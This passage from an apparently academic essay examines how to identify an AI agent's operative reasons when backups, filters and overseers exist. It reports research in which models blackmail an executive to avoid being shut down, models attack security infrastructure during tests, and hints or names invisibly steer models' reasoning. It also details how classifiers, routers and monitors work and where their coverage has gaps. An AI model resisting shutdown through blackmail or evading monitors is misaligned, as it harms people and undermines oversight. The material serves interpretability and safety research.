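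The word "counterweight" can also mislead, because it depends only on the sign of γ. One direction in the Mistral model has an own value of 0.302 and a γ of −0.083, so it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and 0.39 when the core's signal is reversed. Its contribution grows as the core weakens, but it never opposed the right verdict. Repair releases an existing opposition in many of the directions Ahmad and colleagues studied, including the one in Gemma, but not in all of them.

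### Was the backup idle?

Frankfurt's Black contributes nothing to Jones's decision. A dormant component that switches on only after an ablation would resemble him, because we could remove it from the original run without changing what happened or why. A counterweight is already part of the actual sequence, where it pushes against the output. It is more like a partial mask on the core's contribution than a second cause that would replace it.

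The two readings make different predictions, which we can compare with what Gong and colleagues found for the eight backups in GPT-2 small.

| Measurement | Dormant part that switches on | Part that was already opposing | The eight backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact network | None | Negative | Positive, 0.57 in total |
| Margin after switching off only this part | No change | Rises | Falls by 0.30 |
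| Response as the primary heads weaken | May be none until a threshold | Gradual from the start | Gradual from the start |
| Margin after freezing this part, with the primary heads removed | Falls | Falls | Falls by 0.57 |

The third row comes from an experiment in which Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by a quarter at a time. At each stage they measured how much further the margin fell when they also removed a backup. The average extra drop grew in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The dose account predicts a response of this shape, and Ahmad and colleagues also found gradual responses in most of the backup heads they tested.

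But the first two rows count against both readings. In the original run, the backups were already active and, taken together, made a minor contribution to the right name. They resemble a second generator that already supplies some of a building's current and supplies more as the first one fails. The comparison with Black therefore exaggerates how separate they were from what happened.

Much of the recovery still seems to come from released opposition. Gong and colleagues report that the total direct effect of the 133 heads outside both groups rose from −0.77 to +0.39 after the name movers were removed. That gain of about 1.17 slightly exceeds the backups' gain of 1.11, so roughly half of the recovery among the heads came from a group whose net effect had been against the right name. The group total can hide differences between individual heads, and some of them may also have begun to help.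 Backup and released opposition may both contribute to recovery in the same network.

A head's label can depend on how researchers measure it. Gong and colleagues cite head 6 in layer 10 as a dormant backup because its direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish the same head's γ from zero. The results are compatible because Gong's group removed three heads and measured direct effects, while Ahmad's group adjusted two and measured the total effect of a swap.

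Freezing a component at its original value can't show whether it is dormant or a counterweight. A frozen dormant component can't switch on and a frozen counterweight can't stop opposing, so the margin falls in both cases. Better evidence would come from measuring each component's total effect in the intact network, then weakening the primary heads in small steps on one sentence at a time.

Researchers could also look for ordinary sentences on which the primary heads produce a weak signal, instead of ablating the heads. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can create internal values that no real input would produce, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. A component that responds only to those values should not change when the signal is weak on an ordinary sentence, while a counterweight should change with the signal.

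The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters when a tester edits the input instead of the network. Editing the input leaves every component intact, so a backup that responds only to damage would stay inactive. A counterweight would respond, because the signal it opposes has weakened. The agent's output would then change by less than the direct effect of the components that detect bank details. This smaller change would be the real net effect of the bank details on the decision, so it would not be a false negative.

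### Why a component is not yet a reason

Knowing exactly which heads raised the logit for "Mary" explains how the network produced the name. But the operative reason is information in the sentence, roughly that Mary and John are the two people mentioned and that John is giving the drink. To identify that reason, a researcher must also show what information the heads carried and where in the input it came from.

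A component can carry a model's verdict without revealing anything about the reason for it. The core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found help separate statements the model will call true from those it will call false, but we can't learn from their values which remembered fact led the model to reject a particular statement. Similarly, if a neuron in the email agent were active before every refusal, an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the agent was refusing because of the bank details or the unlisted address.

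McGrath and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers responsible for erasure respond to the network's own calculations, and so may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text. They also note that researchers have not settled whether the right units to study are neurons, groups of neurons or something else.

A backup can also take over from another component without changing the reason for the output. The known backups in GPT-2 small attend to the right name almost six times as strongly as other heads do on average. When the name movers are missing, the backups draw on the same word in the same sentence, so the reason may stay the same. The email agent's fallback rule, by contrast, changes the reason for refusing from the bank details to the unlisted address.

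If a researcher ablates the heads that read the bank details and the agent still refuses, other heads may have read the same details, or the agent may have started relying on the address instead. It would help to repeat the ablation with the address approved. If the agent still refused, the address could not be sustaining the refusal. The researcher could then change the bank details to see whether the remaining heads were responding to them.

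## Reasoning steps that return after deletion

A researcher who can't identify the right heads or neurons can still edit the text a model writes before its answer. Suppose the email agent writes twelve sentences of reasoning, one of which notes that the client file contains bank details, and then declines. Deleting that sentence is a weak test of whether the bank details led the agent to decline. If the other eleven sentences stay, some of them may repeat the idea or already contain the conclusion. If the model instead rewrites everything after the deletion, it may make the same point a few sentences later, because the bank details are still in the file.

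### When the rest of the reasoning stays

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed one step at a time in five models' reasoning on mathematics problems. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", had another model paraphrase it, or overwrote the network's activity on it with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes made a meaningful difference to whether the model reached the right answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among the steps, which let the model recover the answer from the others.

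They therefore looked for a small set of steps that would be enough for the model to succeed. They removed sentences that stated the answer and cut each chain to the shortest opening that still let the model succeed in at least four out of five tries. Then they deleted further steps, restoring any it could not succeed without. When they used signals from inside the network to choose the deletions, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set. Deleting in random order left 22% to 33%. Since a random order does nearly as well, many different sets of steps may be enough, and whether a step survives may depend on which others were deleted first.

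The text of the reasoning was a poor guide to which steps the answer needed. When an outside language model chose the deletions from the text alone, 31% to 43% of the steps remained, which is worse than random. These results all come from mathematics, where several methods can lead to the same correct answer and models often check their work. Reasoning about whether to send a file may be less repetitive.

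### When the model writes the rest again

*Resampling* means running a model many times from a chosen point in its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generate 100 continuations that keep a sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something in its place. They define the sentence's *resampling importance* as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of final answers, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), where pₖ is the probability of answer k when the model rewrites the sentence and qₖ is its probability when the sentence stays. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

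The model often replaces a sentence with one that means the same thing, and these runs provide little evidence about whether the sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore define *counterfactual importance* using only the runs in which the replacement differs in meaning. A program represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for the whole dataset.

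The choice of method changes which sentences seem to matter. Earlier researchers had often interrupted a model and forced it to answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues did this on ten hard mathematics problems, calculations had the largest effect. When they measured counterfactual importance instead, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work ranked highest. A calculation can change an interrupted model's answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain.

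Checking only the replacement sentence still misses an idea that comes back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore delete repeatedly. After each deletion, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they restart the model from that point, and they repeat this until nothing matches. An idea's *resilience* is the number of deletions it takes before the idea stops reappearing. *Counterfactual++ importance* is the KL divergence calculated only from runs in which the idea never returns.

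In an invented example, the email agent writes that the file contains bank details and then declines in 90 of 100 continuations. A tester deletes the sentence and generates 100 new continuations. In 40 of them, the agent immediately restates the deleted sentence in other words, and it declines in 36 of those. In another 40, it writes something else first but mentions the bank details later, and it also declines in 36 of those. In the last 20, it never mentions the bank details, and it declines in 8.

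| Measure | Runs used | Share that decline | KL divergence from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance | All 100 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual importance | 60 with a different replacement | 73% | 0.11 |
| Counterfactual++ importance | 20 in which the idea never returns | 40% | 0.75 |

The 20 runs in the last row suggest that the idea matters a great deal and that the agent usually returns to it, although a tester who looked at all 100 runs would think the sentence made little difference. If the agent mentions the bank details again after the first and second deletions in a run but not after the third, the idea's resilience in that run is three.

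The last measure also has a weakness, because the tester selects those 20 runs by what happened in them. Perhaps the agent mistook the file for a public brochure in most of them. That mistake would explain both why it never mentioned the bank details and why it agreed to send the file, so the measure would exaggerate the idea's influence.

Resampling can also miss a step completely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model that is working out whether a logical expression is true and can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. Each intermediate result is logically necessary, in that a different result could have led to a wrong answer. But rewriting a step never changes the success rate, because the model always recovers. This is the same kind of false negative that the removal test produces, and here the backup is the model's own competence.

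### Forcing a different step

Researchers can prevent a model from repeating a reasoning step by replacing that step with a contradictory one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, did this and let the model write the rest. They estimated each step's *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is high if corrupting the step repeatedly turns a correct answer into a wrong one. On ten questions, pruning the steps that seemed dispensable raised the average PNS from 0.41 to 0.88 and the minimum from 0.21 to 0.67.

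Some of this rise is arithmetic, since discarding low scores raises the average of the rest. Steps may also become more necessary once their duplicates are removed, just as a second assassin matters more if the first doesn't act. The averages don't show how much each effect contributes. A low score can also be a false negative, if the model used the step but recovered from the corrupted version.

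Much of the redundancy may come from checks that change nothing. Chen and colleagues looked at what two models did after reaching a first answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Another approach leaves the whole text in place but stops the model from reading one sentence. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to a sentence from everything after it and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Since the later text is fixed, the model cannot write the idea again. The results tended to agree with those from resampling in 19 of 20 reasoning traces, though the average correlation was only 0.20. As with simple deletion, another sentence that restates the blocked one can still supply the same information.

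### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied their measures to a scenario from earlier research published by Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. They often write things like "My primary goal is survival" in their reasoning, which makes self-preservation look like the reason they acted.

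The researchers studied four reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and a version of DeepSeek-R1). From each, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail, and they generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its role.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four deletions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a 50–50 choice between two outcomes by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle that his affair would come out, had more influence. This ranking appeared only when the researchers excluded runs in which the deleted idea came back. Ordinary counterfactual importance differed little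 between kinds of sentence.

The result for plans is less surprising than it looks, because a trace is unlikely to end in blackmail if the rest of it contains no sentence resembling a plan to blackmail Kyle, whatever caused the plan to be missing. The same kind of selection should make self-preservation look important, since survival may matter least in the runs with no mention of it. Yet the blackmail rate hardly changed when sentences about self-preservation were absent, which makes their small effect more convincing.

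But the measure removes an idea only from the point of deletion onwards. If Alex writes in both its third and tenth sentences that it must prevent the wipe, deleting the tenth leaves the third in place. Other kinds of sentence can also convey the threat. In one, which the researchers class as expressing urgency, Alex notes that the board will decommission it in less than seven minutes.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

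Researchers can also insert a sentence, rather than delete one, and see whether the model changes course. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested another approach. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models, or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they sampled many sentences from the model itself at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

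The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing (reporting someone's misconduct). Some of the model's own sentences cut these rates by as much as 100%. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of its own sentences. A tester who relied on handwritten edits could therefore conclude that the written reasoning has little influence on the decision, when the model had just ignored sentences that didn't fit.

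The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences but 32.3% of its own. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The contrast may also arise because a sampled sentence responds to what the model has just written. For example, "However, that's speculative" criticises a particular idea, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the sentence's content rather than its author.

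Inserting self-preservation sentences had almost no effect whether they were handwritten or sampled, which agrees with the deletion results.

### Is the talk of survival a rationalisation?

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly after-the-fact rationalisations, and that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that *writing about* survival has little effect. A sentence can correctly report the reason for an action without influencing the action. Someone who says "I'm hungry" and then eats a sandwich would have eaten it even without saying so, but they still ate because they were hungry.

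The prompt announced the wipe in every run. Deleting every sentence about survival therefore leaves the threat in the prompt, where it may influence the plan directly. Survival is also a consideration in the plan itself, since one planning sentence is to expose the affair unless Kyle *cancels the wipe*.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to change the prompt as well as the reasoning. The table gives the predictions for runs in which the model never writes about survival.

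| How the threat works | Prompt threatens Alex | Prompt does not threaten Alex |
|---|---|---|
| It plays no part | Blackmail continues | Blackmail continues |
| It acts directly from the prompt | Blackmail continues | Blackmail falls |
| It acts only through sentences about survival | Blackmail falls | Blackmail stays low |

The existing results fill in only the first column. They count against the third row but can't decide between the other two.

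The changed prompt should have Kyle wipe a different system and keep the affair, the deadline and his sole control. If it removed the wipe altogether, Alex would have nothing to demand, so blackmail would probably fall whether or not Alex cares about its own survival. If the models blackmailed Kyle just as often when he was wiping another system, self-preservation would not be necessary for the blackmail. It might still have caused the blackmail in the original runs, with another motive as a backup. The emails suggest at least two such motives. They describe a conflict between Alex's approach and the company's new strategy, and in one of them an employee asks for ideas to stop the wipe. To rule out self-preservation, researchers would have to remove these motives too and find that the threat to Alex still made no difference.

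Calling a sentence a rationalisation also implies that the decision came first. Researchers could check this by looking at continuations that start just before the sentence. If nearly all of them already end in blackmail, the sentence came too late to make much difference. In a separate experiment on job applications, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

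Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding, say that it isn't definitive, and note that a model's internal processing may differ from its text. To support the result, they argue that a model reasoning about a complex situation has to write down its goals and conclusions, because it can't do all the work in a single pass through the network. This is plausible for a plan with several steps, but less so for a goal as simple as avoiding the wipe, which the model can pick up from the emails each time it produces a word.

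### Reasoning written under a hint

A consideration can shape a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions, asking each one 100 times with a hint in favour of a wrong option and 100 times without it. One such hint was a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points and, for each, picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

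They then transplanted this reasoning into a prompt that contained the question but no hint. They used the first sentence, then the first two, and so on to the end, and had the model finish each version 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible. The model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

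Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint biases many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to go back, rather than making the model invent a justification for an answer it has already chosen. They point out that such hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model just adopted the hinted answer and argued for it.

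The evidence is a little weaker because the chains were selected for ending in the hinted answer. Transplanting more of any chain should make the answer it ends in more likely, even if no hint influenced the chain. A useful comparison would be chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The gradual rise still shows that the text alone can move the model towards the answer. The evidence that the hint had an influence comes from the original comparison between hinted and unhinted prompts.

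Hidden influences on hiring decisions seem to work in a similar way. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting their gender and ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity almost never appear in models' reasoning, but the names affected which other points appeared, such as whether the candidate was too senior. A statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men to which kinds of sentence appeared, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

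Removing a reason from the prompt doesn't remove the influence it has already had on the agent's written reasoning. Suppose a tester lets the email agent write half its reasoning about the original file, then swaps in a copy without the bank details and asks it to continue. The agent may still decline because its earlier sentences make a refusal likely, even if none of them mentions the bank details. To remove all influence of the bank details, the tester has to discard the reasoning and start again with the edited file, which allows the fallback rule to take effect.

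## Fallback rules and downstream filters in deployed systems

The email agent's fallback rule and filter are simplified versions of safeguards that AI companies describe in their documents. Deployed systems have more backups than the email agent, and some act before the model can choose. An auditor therefore has to ask separately why the model chose as it did and why the whole system produced the outcome it did.

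### How developers layer their safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection for Astra, the company's most capable widely released model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse certain requests. It also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A fast classifier scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and passes anything it flags to a slower model that can block the response. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the activity inside Astra's network as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful text, the system pauses the response until a separate check determines whether to block the rest.

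Another monitor checks Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that it is going beyond its instructions. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review a paused task before it continues. If another company's program uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

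Some systems send a flagged request to a different model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers send suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5 and several other models. When a classifier declines a request, the API can pass it to another Claude model. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to that model, a practice Anthropic calls sticky routing.

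Developers also decide what happens when a component is unavailable. If the second Claude model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the original refusal. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means denying the action if nobody can check it.

These arrangements create new problems for the removal test. Suppose a tester deletes a phrase from a refused request and tries again an hour later. The request may now succeed because the second model is no longer overloaded, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the phrase had caused the refusal. The reason can also lie outside the request. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a whole organisation's access to its cybersecurity models over suspicious activity if the organisation hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. An innocent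 user would then get an error because of what a colleague asked earlier, and rewording the request wouldn't help.

### How often the layers act

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a system in which classifiers that use little compute screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that use more. The figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately broad.

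The rates can also vary widely between subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The blocked queries included a safety margin of questions that were very probably harmless, and the company expected many false positives. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

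The research group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. These figures combine the model's refusals with blocks by the other layers. OpenAI tested Astra's responses alone, and the model scored 0.978 out of 1 for not refusing harmless biology prompts. The two tests used different prompts, so the difference between their results does not show how many harmless requests the filters blocked.

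### Four cases

Suppose an employee again asks the email agent to send a client file to an outside address, and the company's safeguards keep logs in Anthropic's format. The file stays inside the company in each of the following cases.

1. The agent finds bank details and declines. The filter blocks nothing.
2. The agent overlooks the bank details and starts to send the file because the employee asked it to. The filter blocks the message because it carries a client file.
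3. The agent starts to write that it won't send the file because of the bank details. Meanwhile the filter, which in this version also reads requests, flags this one. It cuts off the reply and prevents any message from leaving.
4. A router flags the request before the agent reads it and passes it to a second model. That model finds the bank details and declines.

| Case | Operative reason for the model's choice | Operative reason for the outcome | What the log shows |
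|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines, filter idle | Bank details | Bank details | An ordinary text reply and no block |
| Model complies, filter blocks | The employee's request | The message carried a client file | Part of a message, then the stop reason "refusal" |
| Both act | Bank details | Bank details and the request for a client file, each enough alone | Part of a written refusal, then the stop reason "refusal" |
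| Router replaces the model | None for the original agent; bank details for the second model | Bank details | An entry naming both models and the category that triggered the switch, then a text reply |

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stop reason "refusal" means that a classifier intervened, whereas a model's own refusal arrives as standard text. An auditor who searched the logs for "refusal" would therefore find the second and third cases but miss the first, in which the model itself refused. Confusingly, Anthropic's documentation sometimes says that a model "declined" when a classifier stopped the request.

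In the first case, the filter may have run without affecting the outcome. The low-compute classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe screen every exchange, including those where the model refuses. Only the classifiers that need more compute are held in reserve, like Black in Frankfurt's example.

The second and third cases have the same stop reason, so the auditor has to read what the agent wrote before the filter cut it off. If the text is only a few polite opening words, it will not show whether the agent was about to agree or decline. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal, which is sensible for a program that must not act on half a message. But an auditor needs a saved copy, because the two cases can look identical without it.

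The router in the fourth case resembles the railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station. The router explains why the second model made the decision, but not why that model declined to send the file. If the second model had agreed, the same routing would have led to a different outcome. The original agent has no operative reason because it never chose.

Sticky routing makes the fourth case harder to recognise. On a later turn, the log contains no entry for a switch, because no classifier stopped anything on that turn. It records an attempt by the second model and none by the model the user requested. To learn why the second model ran, the auditor has to go back to the turn on which the switch happened.

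Even a complete log usually records only which component acted and a broad category such as "cyber", and the category is sometimes blank. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything objectionable. Finding the passage responsible requires further tests on the classifier. In the first case, those tests must also cover the agent's own mention of bank details.

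### "The filter would have stopped it anyway"

When the agent declines and an idle filter would have blocked the message, the agent's reason still made a difference to its choice. If there had been no bank details and the address had been approved, the agent would have agreed to send the file, and the filter would have acted only after that. The reason made no difference to the outcome if the filter is reliable, because the file would have stayed inside the company anyway.

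The claim about the outcome also needs evidence, because a filter's average success rate doesn't show that it would have caught the particular requests the model handled badly. Suppose a model wrongly agrees to 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and its filter misses a tenth of dangerous requests. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 2 of the 20 should get through. If the filter tends to miss the same requests as the model, all 20 might. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

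The difference between the model's choice and the system's outcome matters most when someone might remove the filter. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 requests for files that they ought to decline. One declines 990 and the other declines 600. A perfect filter blocks the rest and masks the difference between the agents, so the company sees no leaks from either. Without the filter, the first agent would leak 10 files and the second would leak 400.

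This matters even when a company only narrows a filter. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, Fable 5 began to answer many questions that the system had previously sent to another model, so Fable 5's own judgement now affected what users received. Coverage can also vary between products. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

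Evaluators also need to know what a model chooses without help from its filters. For this reason, OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without system-level safeguards. In another test, it gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI says these safeguards were in observation-only mode. A filter that records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing, lets researchers see the model's choice and the filter's response in the same run.

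Filter logs from ordinary use can provide some of the same information. OpenAI says it wants future models to be so well aligned that its misalignment safeguards never have to act. If a reliable filter checks everything a model writes and never blocks anything, that is good evidence about the model. A router that blocks requests before the model sees them provides no such evidence, however often it acts.

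Evaluators must also make sure they are testing the right model. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes a testing tool that can send a request to Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 declines it. Evaluators who turn this option on and look only at the answers may credit Fable 5 with decisions that Opus made.

Users who ask why they didn't get an answer need to know which component stopped it. When someone asks Fable 5 about a blood test and a broad classifier sends the question elsewhere, it would be false to say that Fable 5 thought the question was dangerous. Anthropic shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users who want to know what to do next also need to know about the idle backups. If the email agent says only that it declined because of the bank details, the employee may remove them and be surprised by a second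 refusal. A better reply would add that the address also needs approval, without suggesting that the address was why the agent declined the first time.

### Meaningful human control

If several components can determine an outcome, it may be unclear which people are in control of the system and responsible for what it does. This worry became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments discussed a principle of "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a philosophical account of the principle based on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. They set out two necessary conditions as requirements for designers:

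- *Tracking:* the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace the outcome of the system's operation back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

Tracking corresponds to reasons-responsiveness, and tracing plays a role similar to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. The main difference is that the reasons and the responsibility belong to people, while the mechanism includes a machine. The machine doesn't have to understand morality or regard itself as responsible. For the email agent, tracking requires the system to respond to the company's concern for privacy and to bank details in a file. Tracing requires that the company can identify someone responsible for the result, such as the manager who approved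 the privacy policy.

Both conditions apply to the system as a whole, so a carefully designed filter could help a system meet the tracking condition even if its model gave no weight to privacy. The condition is useful for deciding whether a company should deploy the system. But, as with guidance control, meeting the condition does not show which reason led to a particular refusal.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the account contains an ambiguity that must be resolved before designers can apply it. The wording of the tracking condition leaves some difficult questions open. "The relevant moral reasons of the humans" might mean the considerations that these people have in mind, or the considerations that really count in favour of an action, which they may have overlooked. The condition also doesn't specify whose reasons the agent should follow when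 people disagree. For example, the developer may want the email agent to protect client data, while the employee sincerely believes that the client needs the file sent at once.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make tracking more specific for cars that can drive themselves while a human remains ready to take over. They compare tracking with a concept of control from engineering and traffic psychology. In such a car, the machine steers like the student in Fischer and Ravizza's driving lesson, and the human is like the instructor, who has controls but never has to use them.

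The tracing condition also depends on records. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, so it says it can't always explain in detail why its monitor ended a conversation. A company might therefore be able to identify the manager responsible for approving a monitor but not the operative reason the monitor ended a particular conversation.

### An overseer who never steps in

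Suppose the company also employs Priya to watch the email agent and stop any message that would expose client data. She has never had to stop one. Whether she is an idle intervener like Black depends partly on what the agent does.

If the agent declines because of the bank details, Priya is a backup, since she would have acted only if it had agreed to send the file. Unlike Black, who is ready to bring about the same act that Jones performs anyway, Priya is ready to block a message the agent tries to send. If the agent sends a file and she reads the message and lets it go, it leaves the company partly because she didn't stop it. She is then no longer a backup, and we can ask why she allowed it.

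The account of meaningful human control can count Priya as part of the controlling system on both occasions. Its conditions concern how people have designed the system and what the system can respond to, so she can contribute to control without intervening. We can still call her idle when we explain a particular refusal, just as a fire crew can be idle on a day without fires and still be part of a town's protection.

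She contributes only if she can actually intervene. If the agent sends messages in a second and she reads them the next morning, she can't stop any of them. OpenAI tries to deal with this problem in its training runs and evaluations by specifying what its staff should do when they are unsure. When its monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The agents may still do some damage before anyone pauses them.

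The default action can also determine whether an overseer is idle. Suppose the email system sends a message unless Priya objects within ten minutes. If she is asleep, the message goes out without any decision from her. Under the fail-closed rule that OpenAI recommends for sensitive actions, the message would wait for her approval, so every message sent would depend on something she did. Requiring her approval would not by itself give the company meaningful control over what its agent sends. If Priya approved every message without opening the attachment, the bank details could not influence her decision.

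## Testing for the operative reason when a backup exists

To find the operative reason, an auditor has to combine several tests, because each fails on some arrangement of reasons and backups. Consider three invented versions of the email agent. Each receives the usual request to send a client file with bank details to an unlisted address. The company has switched the filter off, so the auditor records only whether the agent declines.

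- Agent A declines because of the personal data, and its address rule stays idle.
- Agent B ignores personal data and declines because its address rule fires.
- Agent C always applies both rules, and either would be enough.

### Three agents that the removal test cannot tell apart

The table gives the share of runs in which each agent declines.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
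| Change nothing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Remove the data | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Remove the data, freeze the address rule as it actually ran | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Keep the data, disable the address rule | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Remove the data, disable the address rule | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The plain removal test compares the first two rows. The refusal rate barely falls for any agent, so a tester would conclude that the data played no part in any of the decisions. More runs would not help much, because reliably distinguishing 0.95 from 0.96 would take thousands per agent, and agents A and C have the same rates in both rows.

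In the third row, the tester looks up what the address rule did in the original run, keeps the rule's behavior the same and removes the data. Agent A's rule didn't fire in the original run, so it stays idle and refusals drop to 0.10. The rule fired in agents B and C, so it keeps firing and they keep declining, which distinguishes agent A from the other two.

Only agent B stops declining when the address rule is disabled, because it has no other reason to decline. Only agent C keeps declining in both tests, so the two tests together distinguish all three agents.

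The last row helps reveal backups that the tester has overlooked. Suppose agent A also had a trained habit of caution towards outside recipients, strong enough to make it decline. It would keep declining in the third row and look like agent C. But it would also keep declining in the last row, which would alert the tester that something else was causing the refusals. A refusal rate of 0.08 means that other causes could account for only a few refusals.

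These tests can't distinguish agent C from a fourth agent, D, which checks the address first and declines because of it, with the personal data as a backup reason. Both agents decline in the first four rows and not in the last. To tell them apart, the auditor has to freeze the agent's response to the data as it actually ran and disable the address rule. Agent C still declines, because it declined in response to the data. Agent D never responded to the data, so it sends the file. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the test, freezing the response to each candidate reason in turn.

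Averages can also mislead. If an agent relied on the data in half its runs and on the address in the other half, its rate in the third row would be about 0.53, even though only one of the two reasons was operative in each run. The tester should therefore record what the rule did in each run and freeze it accordingly.

### What each check establishes

The same approach works for other systems, with two further checks for cases where the tester can't freeze or disable anything.

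| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Record whether the backup fired | An idle backup did not produce the decision | A backup that fired and one whose result the system used |
| Freeze the backup and vary the reason | Given what the backup did, the decision depended on the reason | Agents B and C, because a backup that fired hides the reason's effect |
| Disable the backup and keep the reason | The reason is enough without the backup | A reason that acted and one in reserve |
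| Add the reason where it was absent | The reason can produce the decision | An operative reason and an idle backup |
| Compare timing, wording and confidence | Two runs reached the same decision by different routes | The effect of the missing reason and side effects of the edit |

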